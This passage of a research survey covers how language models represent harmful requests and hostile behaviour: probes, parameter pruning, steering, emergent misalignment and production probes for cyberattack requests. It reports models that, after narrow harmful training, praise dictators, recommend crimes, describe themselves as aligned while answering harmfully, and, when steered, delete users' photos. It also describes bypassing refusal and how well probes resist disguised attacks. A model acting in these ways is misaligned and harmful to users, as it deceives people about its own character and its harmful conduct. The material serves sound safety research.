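Here σ₁² is the directions' total squared length along the axis that captures the most of it, σ₂² is the same quantity along the best axis at right angles to the first, and so on. For example, the directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a total squared length of 20, with 3² + 3² = 18 along the horizontal axis and 2 along the vertical. The first axis therefore captures 90% of the total, so the effective rank is 1 if τ is 0.90 and 2 if τ is 0.95.

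With τ at 0.95, the 55 directions had an effective rank of 1 in every layer of the Llama model except the second-to-last. If the directions were equally long and every pair had the same angle between them, a rank of 1 would require that angle to be about 18° (a cosine of about 0.95). In a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the rank fell to 1 only at smaller values of τ.

### What the common baseline contributes

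Comparing every kind of harm with the same baseline can produce this result even if the network has no single concept of harm. For example, a network might have four numbers per activation. The first averages 10 for everyday instructions and 0 for questions. The other three are normally 0, but one rises to 2 for harmful questions about weapons, another for fraud and the third for hate. If everyday instructions are the baseline, subtracting it gives the directions (−10, 2, 0, 0), (−10, 0, 2, 0) and (−10, 0, 0, 2). One axis holds 97% of their squared length, so the effective rank is 1, even though the three harm signals are unrelated. Comparing each kind of harm with harmless questions on the same subject instead would cancel the first number and give a rank of 3.

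Several of Shah and colleagues' other results suggest that something like this happened. Their 55 kinds of harm include tax planning, which has little in common with weapons except that both appear in the same collection of questions. When they grouped similar directions, the groups matched the collection's broader categories no better than chance. "The", "Halifax" and "spokesman" were among the highest-scoring words for both weapons and data theft, and the word "weapon" scored 0.92 out of 1 in a sentence about a chef's kitchen knives. The probes together averaged only 65% accuracy at telling HarmBench requests from school maths problems, where guessing would give 50%, although the middle layers did better.

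Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes, which were still about 87% accurate. Llorente-Saguer found a much larger drop after a similar removal. The two results are compatible because Llorente-Saguer removed the difference between the class averages, which a trained probe's weights need not match. Removing the probe's direction can therefore leave much of that difference in place.

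The steering results are hard to interpret too. Shah and colleagues subtracted the dominant direction from the Llama model's activations, which raised the share of safe answers on JailbreakBench from 89% to as much as 100% and cut the success rate of an automated attack from 94% to 50%. In the Qwen model, the same attack succeeded every time with or without steering. Zhao and colleagues had made models refuse by adding a harm direction, so subtracting one should have made the Llama model less cautious. The sign of the dominant direction may be arbitrary, in which case subtracting it could have added the harm signal. Shah and colleagues report no comparison with random directions, so some of the effect could also come from disrupting the activations in general.

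### Matched pairs for eleven categories

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, avoided the common baseline by matching each harmful request with a harmless one of similar topic and form. One pair asks how to run a fake invoice scheme and how to set up a clean invoice process. They computed a direction v for each of 11 broad categories and a general harm direction g, scaled to length one, from a mixture of all the categories. They then removed the general part from each category's direction:

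residual = v − (v · g) g

If the categories differed only in subject matter, adding a category's residual to a harmless request would not make a model judge the request harmful. Park and colleagues tested this prediction in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with seven to nine billion parameters, using the reply-inversion question from Zhao and colleagues' experiments. In all three models, the residuals for adult content and for hate and harassment often changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". The residuals for four other categories had smaller effects, and those for the remaining five had little or none.

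The categories therefore share a general component, but some also have their own component that affects the model's judgement. The order of the categories was very similar across the three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97, so the models may share a general harm signal and several narrower ones. Some of the agreement may come from the prompts. In one pair, for example, the harmless counterpart of a pornographic screenplay is a romantic drama, so the adult-content residual may contain sexual subject matter, which a chat model could count as harmful in itself.

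The residuals had less consistent effects on refusal. In Qwen, the hate residual raised the share of requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of harmless requests. The illegal-activity residual had a much smaller effect on judgements (5.1 points) but a larger one on refusals (7.1%).

Park and colleagues also found that adding a residual in one layer usually moved later layers towards the general harm direction, more than adding random directions did. This suggests that the network computes its general signal partly from the narrower ones. Two kinds of harm could therefore look separate in an early layer and unified in a later one, which a study of a single layer would miss.

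### Removing the parameters behind harmful answers

Activations change with every prompt, but a network's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, stay fixed. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for parameters that help a model write harmful answers. They collected harmful answers to AdvBench requests from copies of each model that no longer refused, and scored every parameter W by

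score = W × ∂L/∂W

where L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the harmful answer. Setting W to zero lowers L by roughly this score. A negative score therefore means that removing the parameter would raise L and make the harmful answer less likely.

Orgad and colleagues scored the parameters again on everyday Alpaca tasks, this time ignoring the sign, and spared those that mattered most for these tasks. The invented example below shows how the two scores combine.

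| Parameter | Value | ∂L/∂W | Score on harmful answers | Importance for everyday tasks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.20 | 0.01 | Set to zero |
| B | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.24 | 0.30 | Keep, because everyday tasks need it |
| C | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.12 | 0.02 | Keep, because it makes harmful answers less likely |

In three instruction-tuned models, pruning only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 of the eight billion in Llama-3.1-8B, sharply lowered the ratings of their answers to harmful requests. The ratings ran from 0 to 1 and measured how fully and specifically each answer met the request after the model's safeguards had been bypassed in one of several ways. Removing the same number of random parameters of similar size had no effect.

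Pruning reduced harmfulness less on unfamiliar requests. On AdvBench requests set aside for choosing the settings, it could lower the Llama model's harmfulness by 97%, even after the researchers had disabled refusal. On a separate collection under similar conditions, the rating fell by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35.

To test whether different kinds of harm share these parameters, Orgad and colleagues scored the parameters on one category of harm and tested the pruned model on another. They excluded requests that belonged to both categories, such as requests for malware that steals personal data. Pruning the parameters for malware also made the model produce less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm, and nearly every other pair of categories gave a similar result. The parameters for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially with each other but hardly at all with those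 for trivia questions.

The title of the paper's conference version, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, claims more than the experiment supports. The pruned parameters are necessary for much of the harmful output but not sufficient for it, since a model that keeps only those parameters stops working. They are also spread widely. Pruning five to seven consecutive layers disabled refusal, but no similarly short run of layers accounted for harmful answers.

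The shared parameters may also have a role in something other than harm, such as answering requests that the model has learned to decline. After pruning, the Llama model refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. The two Qwen models still answered most of these questions, often after apologising. Financial advice is rarely harmful, but it is close to topics that developers train models to avoid.

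### What pruned models still recognise

Orgad and colleagues found that pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks. The pruned models refused almost every request to explain, so the researchers had to bypass refusal to test this. On a five-point scale, the explanations' average rating fell from 4.6 to 4.2 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in the smaller Qwen model. Training on 30 harmful examples restored much of the pruned models' ability to give harmful answers, so pruning had evidently not erased the underlying knowledge.

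Pruning made the models somewhat worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The pruned Llama model still called every harmful request harmful, but it also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. The smaller Qwen model identified 90% of the harmful requests, down from 99%. The explanations are weaker evidence of recognition than they seem, because the model was told in the prompt that the request was harmful and only had to give the reasons.

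Orgad and colleagues also tried to remove the models' ability to recognise harm. In Llama, they could not do this without destroying the model's general language ability. In the smaller Qwen model, pruning made the model answer "no" whenever they asked whether a request was harmful. The pruning may have removed the model's ability to recognise harm, or only its readiness to say "yes". The Llama result fits the natural abstraction hypothesis fairly well, because a concept that helps a model predict many kinds of text should be hard to separate from its general abilities. The parameters for producing harmful answers, by contrast, can be removed with little damage to the model.

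### Whether safety training creates the unity

Orgad and colleagues found that the ability to produce harmful answers was easiest to separate from ordinary abilities in models with safety training. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness that pruning achieved while lowering accuracy on trivia questions by at most ten percentage points. The researchers disabled refusal only in the instruction-tuned models.

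| Model | Safeguards bypassed | Refusal disabled as well |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 57% | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 95% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 97% | |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 96% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 18% | |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 90% | 40% |
| OLMo 3 7B, early base checkpoint | 47% | |
| OLMo 3 7B, final base checkpoint | 78% | |
| OLMo 3 7B, after imitating example answers | 82% | 39% |
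| OLMo 3 7B, after preference training | 98% | 94% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

The last column matters most because pruning can reduce harmful answers just by making a model refuse more often. Mistral's developers tuned it to follow instructions without explicit safety training, and most of its apparent separation disappeared once the researchers disabled refusal. The same happened in OLMo after the first stage of chat training, when the model learns to imitate example answers. The large change came with preference training, when it learns to favour the better of two answers.

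The Qwen base model is an exception, with as much separation as its instruction-tuned version. Orgad and colleagues suggest that it had already seen examples of refusal, since it refused or gave warnings in 48% of cases before pruning. This can't be the full explanation, because an intermediate OLMo base checkpoint refused or gave warnings in 45% of cases, yet pruning reduced its harmfulness by only 55%. The OLMo stages also differ in their data and methods, and they acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could show which difference matters.

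Greater separation did not make the model safer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 models gave unsafe answers on the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The rate fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after the first stage of chat training. It then rose during preference training, the stage that greatly increased separation, and was 3.9% in the final chat model.

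These results weaken the argument that the overlap between malware and hate speech is evidence of a natural abstraction. Developers put malware, hate speech, pornography and some financial advice on one list of things to decline. Training on that list rewards a model for treating them alike, whether or not they have anything else in common. The refusals of harmless financial questions suggest that the parameters reflect the list at least in part. If several developers use similar lists, their models could also share a category that none of them would have learned from ordinary text.

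The evidence for this is indirect because Orgad and colleagues report transfer from one kind of harm to another only for instruction-tuned models. The OLMo comparison measures how well harmful answers separate from ordinary abilities, not whether malware and hate speech share parameters. A base model might already use the same parameters for both but also need them for everyday text. Repeating the transfer test on base models would help, but pruning also does more general damage to these models, which could reduce every kind of harmful output at once.

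Probes also separate harmful from harmless prompts in base models, so safety training is a less likely explanation for the harm directions in activations. Safety training may therefore unify how a model produces or withholds harmful answers more than how it recognises harmful requests.

### Harm to the model and harm to the user

Harms also differ in who suffers them. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction for pain in 25 models from five families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used 100 sentences about physical, emotional, social, moral and cognitive pain, and 100 control sentences about related things such as fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. They took the difference between the average activations for the two sets and removed the main ways in which the control sentences varied. The resulting direction separated new pain sentences from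 new controls well in both base and instruction-tuned models.

They then measured this direction in 420 short conversations, just before the model replied. In some, the user insulted, threatened or manipulated the model. In others, the user described their own grief, abuse or injury. The figures are in standard deviations from the average conversation.

| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
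|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| User's own suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 |
| Kind words to the model | −0.03 | −0.65 | −0.58 |

In all 25 models, harm aimed at the model scored higher on the pain direction than the user's suffering did. Conversations with users in physical pain scored lowest of all 21 types, below those with people asking factual questions. Scores on the fear and negative-emotion directions rose for both kinds of harm. The models therefore seem to have some signals for bad events in general and at least one that depends on who is harmed.

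Other features of the conversations explain part of this difference. Kind words to the model scored 0.32 above neutral conversations, so being addressed appears to raise the score by itself. Tagliabue and colleagues also rewrote insults so that users aimed them at themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". This removed only about half of the pain score's rise above neutral conversations, and the other half presumably reflects the hostile wording. Averages of word meanings, which ignore word order, did not reproduce the gap between the two victims.

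The direction may represent harm to whoever speaks next, rather than harm to the model specifically. When Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the assistant delivered the insults and the user was about to reply, about three quarters of the gap remained. The gap also persisted when the model played a nurse, a talking dog or a teapot. But only about a fifth of it remained when they presented the same lines as dialogue between two characters in a book. A detector based on this direction could therefore miss an attack on a third party, which is the case that matters most for a system that protects others.

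The choice of baseline affects these directions as much as it affected Shah and colleagues' probes. The pain direction had a cosine of only 0.21 with the direction for negative emotion, but the researchers had found the pain direction by subtracting controls that included negative emotion. When they used neutral sentences as the baseline for both directions, the cosine was 0.77. So the same models can appear to have one broad representation of bad experiences or several narrow ones, depending on what the researcher subtracts.

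By contrast, steering along the pain direction affected destructive choices, whether they harmed the user or the model itself, but not deception. The researchers steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained further to discuss its own states. It chose a button that deleted the user's photos over one that did nothing in 75% of trials, compared with 13% when steered along random directions and 0% without steering. It chose to delete its own weights equally often, but it almost never chose to give the user a false answer.

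The steered model may make these choices because the direction draws it towards whichever option describes something destructive, not because it prefers harm. On 52% of prompts, it named the harmful button both when asked which button was better to press and when asked which was worse.

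## Emergent misalignment and a shared direction for hostile behaviour

In most of the experiments so far, the harm came from a user's request and the model only had to judge it. A model can also become hostile itself. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

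*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that, after training on insecure code, Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment therefore seems to depend on what the code implies about its writer's intent. However, Nadaf did not see this difference in the answers of Qwen2.5-14B, which were misaligned 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version.

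*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, rather than on code. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. A version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree, so the link between different kinds of bad behaviour can form without safety training.

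"Misaligned" covers more than hostile intent. In the usual test, a second model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment but is coherent. A plan to enslave humanity, a sexist remark and dangerous medical advice can all qualify.

### A direction shared by versions of Qwen2.5-14B

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that models made hostile by different harmful datasets share a direction for that hostility. The team's earlier experiments on Qwen2.5-14B show how the method works. One version of the model, trained on bad medical advice, gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time. The researchers averaged its activations over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, and used the difference as a direction. When they added this direction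 to the original chat model's activations, up to 50% of its answers were misaligned.

Conversely, removing a single such direction from a second medical version with fewer trained parameters lowered its misalignment rate from 11.25% to 1%. Removing a direction taken from that version also lowered the rate from 20.2% to 4.5% in a version trained on reckless advice about extreme sports. The direction therefore affects behaviour and is not specific to medicine.

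A further experiment complicated this result. The team had trained these versions with adapters, which are small additions to a model's weight matrices. The smallest kind adds two vectors, a and b, to one matrix W, which then turns an input x into

Wx + (a·x)b

At each token, the adapter adds the direction b to the residual stream, scaled by the product a·x. One such adapter was enough to make the model misaligned, but its b had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the mean-difference direction at the same layer. Activations in this model contain 5,120 numbers, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.014. By this measure the two directions are nearly unrelated, although both cause misalignment.

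One explanation the researchers suggest is that both directions may contain the same harmful component along with a lot of noise. Removing the mean-difference direction from b reduced misalignment by 30%, although it took away only 0.16% of b's squared length (0.04²). Removing the same direction from the whole residual stream at that layer reduced misalignment by 76%, so the overlap with b accounts for only part of the effect.

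Later layers may also turn different directions into similar results. For example, a layer that outputs the larger of two numbers gives the same result for (3, 0) and (0, 3), which are at right angles. When the researchers steered the original model with each direction separately, the changes in later activations reached a cosine similarity of 0.42, well above the value for random directions. Two models could therefore share a representation of hostile behaviour in their later layers even if training produced it through different directions.

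The team also computed directions for sexist, medical and financial misalignment. Their cosine similarities with the general direction ranged from 0.65 to 0.95. The sexist direction made every misaligned answer sexist. Each direction may combine general misalignment with a specific topic, much as Park and colleagues found a general component in different kinds of harmful request.

### Why training produces general malice

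Training the model on bad medical advice also led it to give bad advice on other subjects. Experts surveyed before the results came out did not foresee this. But if every training question is medical, a model that gives bad advice on everything fits the data as well as one that first checks whether the question is about medicine.

Soligo and colleagues did manage to train the narrow behaviour. They added a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. This gave them a direction for narrow misalignment to compare with the general one, and they report three differences:

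- *Loss*: the general solution achieved a lower loss, the error that training tries to reduce.
- *Stability*: the general solution held up better when the researchers perturbed it.
- *Influence*: the general direction had more effect on the model's predictions for the kind of text it first learned from.

The loss and stability results help explain why training settles on general misalignment unless something prevents it. The influence result suggests that the direction already helped the network predict ordinary text before any harmful training, as one would expect of a concept learned from that text. The direction could equally represent malice or how villains talk, because both help predict human writing.

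Nadaf found more direct evidence that a relevant representation exists before training on harmful data. The study gave Qwen2.5-14B the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations were similar across four subjects, including code. Nadaf then trained the model on harmful data while removing the few directions that captured these differences. This lowered misalignment from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions had no effect. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may have blocked learning of that behaviour as well as its generalisation.

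Orgad and colleagues avoided that problem by using their pruning method to remove a small set of parameters before training models on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The pruned models still learned to give bad advice on the subject they were trained on, but they were less misaligned on other subjects than unpruned models. Removing parameters identified with one subject often reduced misalignment after training on another, while removing random parameters did not. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* also reports that different narrow tasks change a model's weights in similar directions, and that blends of the resulting models remain harmful.

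Pruning the parameters a model uses to answer harmful requests did not reduce emergent misalignment. The model's ability to help a malicious user and its tendency to become malicious therefore depend at least partly on different parameters, so results about one may not apply to the other.

### Toxic and sarcastic characters

To find out what the harmful training had changed in GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, the tool Fomin used to split activations into features. They compared 2.1 million features before and after training, steered the model with the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

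The most powerful feature responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters and to prompts for a chatbot to play an unrestricted persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Many of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice.

These features affect behaviour in different ways. The toxic one led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a feature for satire did increase errors. Behaviour also varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Emergent misalignment thus has several components even within one network, and some of them, such as satire, have little to do with hostile intent.

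*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a general explanation of such results. A model that learns to predict text also learns to simulate many kinds of character, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about the Assistant's character. Someone who slips security flaws into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so training a model to do this also makes other malicious behaviour more likely. When the user openly requests insecure code, writing it is only evidence that the Assistant follows instructions, so training on these examples does not make other malicious behaviour more likely.

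A change in the character the model simulates could also explain cases without malice, which a direction for malice could not. For instance, training a model to use archaic bird names can lead it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

If the character comes from human writing, researchers should be able to find the relevant text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the feature analysis in one Llama, one Qwen and two Gemma models. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated such features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

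Training models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. A model can presumably learn from a story that villains exist without learning that the Assistant is one, which fits the account in *The Persona Selection Model*. But the question-and-answer examples also differed from the stories in style and format, and either difference could have affected the result.

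### Misaligned models that describe themselves as aligned

If harmful training turned the Assistant into a consistent villain, we might expect its descriptions of itself to change along with its behaviour. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko tested this with six versions of Qwen2.5-32B in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026). They gave each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. They also collected ten answers to each of 350 questions and counted how many questions got at least one harmful answer.

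The versions trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. The versions trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. Versions of Llama 3.1 70B split into the same two groups.

A malicious model might lie about its character, so these answers do not rule out malice. Still, the models that called themselves aligned also tended to disown their harmful answers when offered a harmless alternative. In every version of the model, the direction for harmful answers was nearly perpendicular to the direction for describing itself as misaligned. The models' behaviour and self-descriptions seem to depend on separate signals, and harmful training can change one much more than the other.

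Weckauff and colleagues also trained a probe on each version to distinguish its harmful answers from its harmless ones, and tested it on the other five. The probes did better than chance in all 30 combinations, most clearly in the middle layers, so even the versions with opposite self-descriptions share some information about harmful answers. That information may not be about malice, because all six versions answered the same questions and a probe could score above chance by detecting which questions tend to get harmful answers.

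### How the training format changes the direction

Soligo and colleagues' medical, financial and sports datasets differ in subject, but all consist of requests for advice. Li, Dai and colleagues tested whether the shared direction persists when the format changes in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They rewrote some of the advice as code, for example by turning a false rule about blood donation into a function that returned the wrong answer. They also used a dataset in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The table gives the average cosine similarity between misalignment directions from models with different training data.

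| Original model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

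The directions match well when both datasets consist of ordinary conversation and poorly when one consists of code. Low cosines alone would not prove that the directions have different effects, as Soligo and colleagues showed with their small adapter. But Li and colleagues also removed the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, and the model's misalignment rate rose from 4.48% to 15.28%. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%. They did not report a comparison with random directions, so part of the increase could come from disturbing the model.

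The match between medical advice and unpopular tastes is odd if the direction represents harm, because liking bad recorder music harms nobody. Training on such tastes can still make a model misaligned, perhaps because they suggest a contrary or unpleasant speaker. A change of character would explain this more easily than a concept of harm.

Li and colleagues reject the idea of a general evil persona. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, they found that a trained model's answers were more harmful the closer the question was to the training data, measured in the original model's activations. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Models that had been told to be evil, or shown examples of evil answers, did not follow this pattern consistently. The correlation may overstate how predictable individual answers are, because the researchers averaged the scores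 of up to 20 questions at a time and reported the result from the best layer. A persona could also produce this pattern if it were stronger in situations that resemble the ones in which the model learned it.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise found that misalignment spreads more evenly across topics than across tasks. When tutoring in other subjects, for instance, models trained on harmful tutoring misbehaved more than models trained on harmful critiques. If the models had acquired a single aim of harming people, the task should have mattered less.

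### Four model families

A direction shared by separately trained networks would be better evidence of a natural concept. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* looked for one in Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models with one to three billion parameters, all trained on the same insecure code. Directions taken from one model family and applied to another failed the tests for specificity, although one from Qwen reduced misbehaviour in Llama from 79 of 115 answers to 33.

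The experiment counted a model as misbehaving when it put code in answers to questions unrelated to programming. This is a malfunction, but it isn't hostile. Each direction was the difference between a model's average activations after and before training, not between malicious and harmless answers. In three of the four models, the model's own direction outperformed the controls. But even if the directions had transferred between models, the experiment would only have shown a shared direction for writing code in the wrong place.

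The stronger evidence for a shared misalignment direction comes from versions of a single model. These versions all started from the same weights, and each round of harmful training could have amplified the same existing structure, so they are not independent learners.

Vetter and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence. They found features for unrestricted personas, sarcasm and manipulation in models from three families. They also steered three of the models with randomly chosen features whose activity had changed during training, and these almost never caused coherent misalignment. But they chose which features to test partly by looking for descriptions like those in earlier studies, so they may have missed features specific to one family. The models had also learned from similar text, which included many of the same villains.

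### Malice, a villain or overlapping features

A network could also become broadly misaligned without a concept of malice or a villainous character. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) argue that strengthening one feature therefore also strengthens features with similar directions. If training moves activations by 2 units along one feature's direction, and a harmful feature's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with it, the activations' projection onto the harmful direction rises by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

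In Gemma, Llama and gpt-oss models, Minegishi and colleagues found that features tied to data that cause misalignment were closer to harmful features than features tied to other data were. Removing the training examples closest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, more than removing random examples or examples a language model had picked out as bad. The overlap explanation also fits Li and colleagues' finding that the effect is strongest near the training data.

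Whether feature overlap competes with the other explanations depends on why the features are close. If they were close only because the network had to fit many features into a limited space, different features should be close together in separately trained networks, and the side effects should differ too. But similar datasets produce similar misbehaviour in several model families. Many of the features are more likely to be close because they occur together in text, as bad advice and cruelty do in the speech of fictional villains. In that case, the overlap may simply be how a network stores the villain character, rather than a competing explanation.

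On present evidence, the idea that models learn a set of stock characters explains more than the idea that they learn a single concept of malice. It accounts for the comic tone, the sarcasm, the effect of unpopular tastes and the bird names. It accounts less well for the models that behave harmfully but describe themselves as aligned, unless training on different datasets brings out different characters. Betley and colleagues' security-course comparison would support either explanation, because a stated purpose changes both the apparent intent and the kind of person who would write the code.

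The two explanations are also compatible. A network needs to represent something that connects sabotaging code with praising a dictator to predict that a character who does one might also do the other, and malice is an obvious candidate. That representation could still be a poor guide to hostile intent in real life, because people's intentions may not match how sinister they sound.

The toxic feature in GPT-4o controls the model's own answers and also responds to characters in ordinary documents, so a similar feature might help a model recognise hostility in others. To test this, researchers could measure the feature's response to four kinds of passage: a polite person planning an attack, a polite person planning something harmless, and a menacing person doing each. The feature should respond to the planned attack whatever the tone if it tracks hostile intent, but mainly to a menacing tone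 if it tracks a stock villain.

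## Telling attack from defence in requests about computer security

Tone and vocabulary are poor guides to hostile intent in computer security, because attackers and defenders use the same technical terms and often ask the same questions. For example, the person who writes malicious software and the defender who finds it on a server both need to know how it survives a restart.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since drawn on the findings to monitor users' requests. Probes suit this job because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway, so they need less than a ten-thousandth of the compute it would take to have a language model check each request.

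### Training and test data

Security experts labelled the short requests. Those labelled as attacks include questions about how to carry out a common attack, and the hard-benign prompts include requests to explain a famous breach or review code for weaknesses. A student might ask a question labelled as an attack, and an intruder might make a request labelled as benign, so the labels describe what someone asks for, not what they plan to do with the answer.

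The training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short, and only 41 were attacks spread over several messages. Long texts, known jailbreaks, and attacks that another model had disguised appeared only in the test data. The long texts were mostly code and up to a million tokens long, and the malicious ones contained a harmful request somewhere in the text. Kramár and colleagues found that training on such texts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so they looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long texts.

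### Finding a short request in a long text

The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. In an invented example, ordinary tokens score −1, the 20 tokens of a harmful request score 9 each, and a stray alarming word in harmless code scores 5. The probe flags any text with an average score above zero.

| Text | Average of all tokens | Highest token | Highest average of ten neighbouring tokens |
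|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in 100 tokens | 1.00 | 9 | 9 |
| Harmful request in 10,000 tokens | −0.98 | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless code, 10,000 tokens, one alarming word | −1.00 | 5 | −0.4 |

Averaging catches the request in the short text but misses it in the long one, where 9,980 ordinary tokens dilute the score. Taking the maximum catches the request in both texts but also flags the harmless code, and such false alarms become more likely as texts get longer. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a stray high score, a maximum over 900,000 tokens would flag 59% of harmless texts. The highest ten-token average gives the right answer in all three cases because a single word cannot raise it much.

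The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests works in this last way, but also learns how to weight the tokens in each window. It missed 3.03% of the attacks in long texts, compared with 99.13% for a linear probe that averaged across tokens. One probe that used only maxima missed none of them but flagged 82.14% of the long harmless texts.

The linear probe was also a weak comparison because the team had tuned the training procedure for larger probes. On a set of unrelated tasks, the team's linear probes had a median AUROC of about 0.81, against roughly 0.95 for ordinary logistic regression. But a more flexible probe, which weighted tokens across the whole text, still missed 87.88% of the long attacks, so poor tuning is not the main cause of the misses.

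### Errors by type of input

The table compares the two probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the same inputs after reading written instructions.

| Test inputs | Linear probe, averaging | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless inputs flagged* | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long texts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short hard-benign prompts | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
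| Hard-benign conversations | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | |
| Short requests | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long texts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks disguised by a model | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The selected probe caught over 91% of short attacks and flagged under 7% of short hard-benign prompts. This is encouraging, because a detector that responded to any security vocabulary would have flagged most of both. But the two kinds of prompt also contain different requests, and Kramár and colleagues did not match them by topic or report a word-count classifier. The probe could therefore be using the kind of dataset shortcut that Fomin found.

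The evidence is also thinnest for hard-benign examples, which matter most for judging intent. The reported percentages are based on only 149 short hard-benign prompts and 61 hard-benign conversations. When the researchers chose each probe's threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary requests 25 times as heavily as one on a hard-benign prompt. This is sensible for a product that most people use for things other than computer security, but it means they did not set the thresholds mainly to separate attackers from defenders.

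A combined system uses the probe alone when the probe's score is very high or very low, and passes all other inputs to a language model. Passing about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The selected probe missed 42.46% of the disguised attacks, even though the attacker model had only one attempt at each.

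### Alarming words in requests about biology and chemistry

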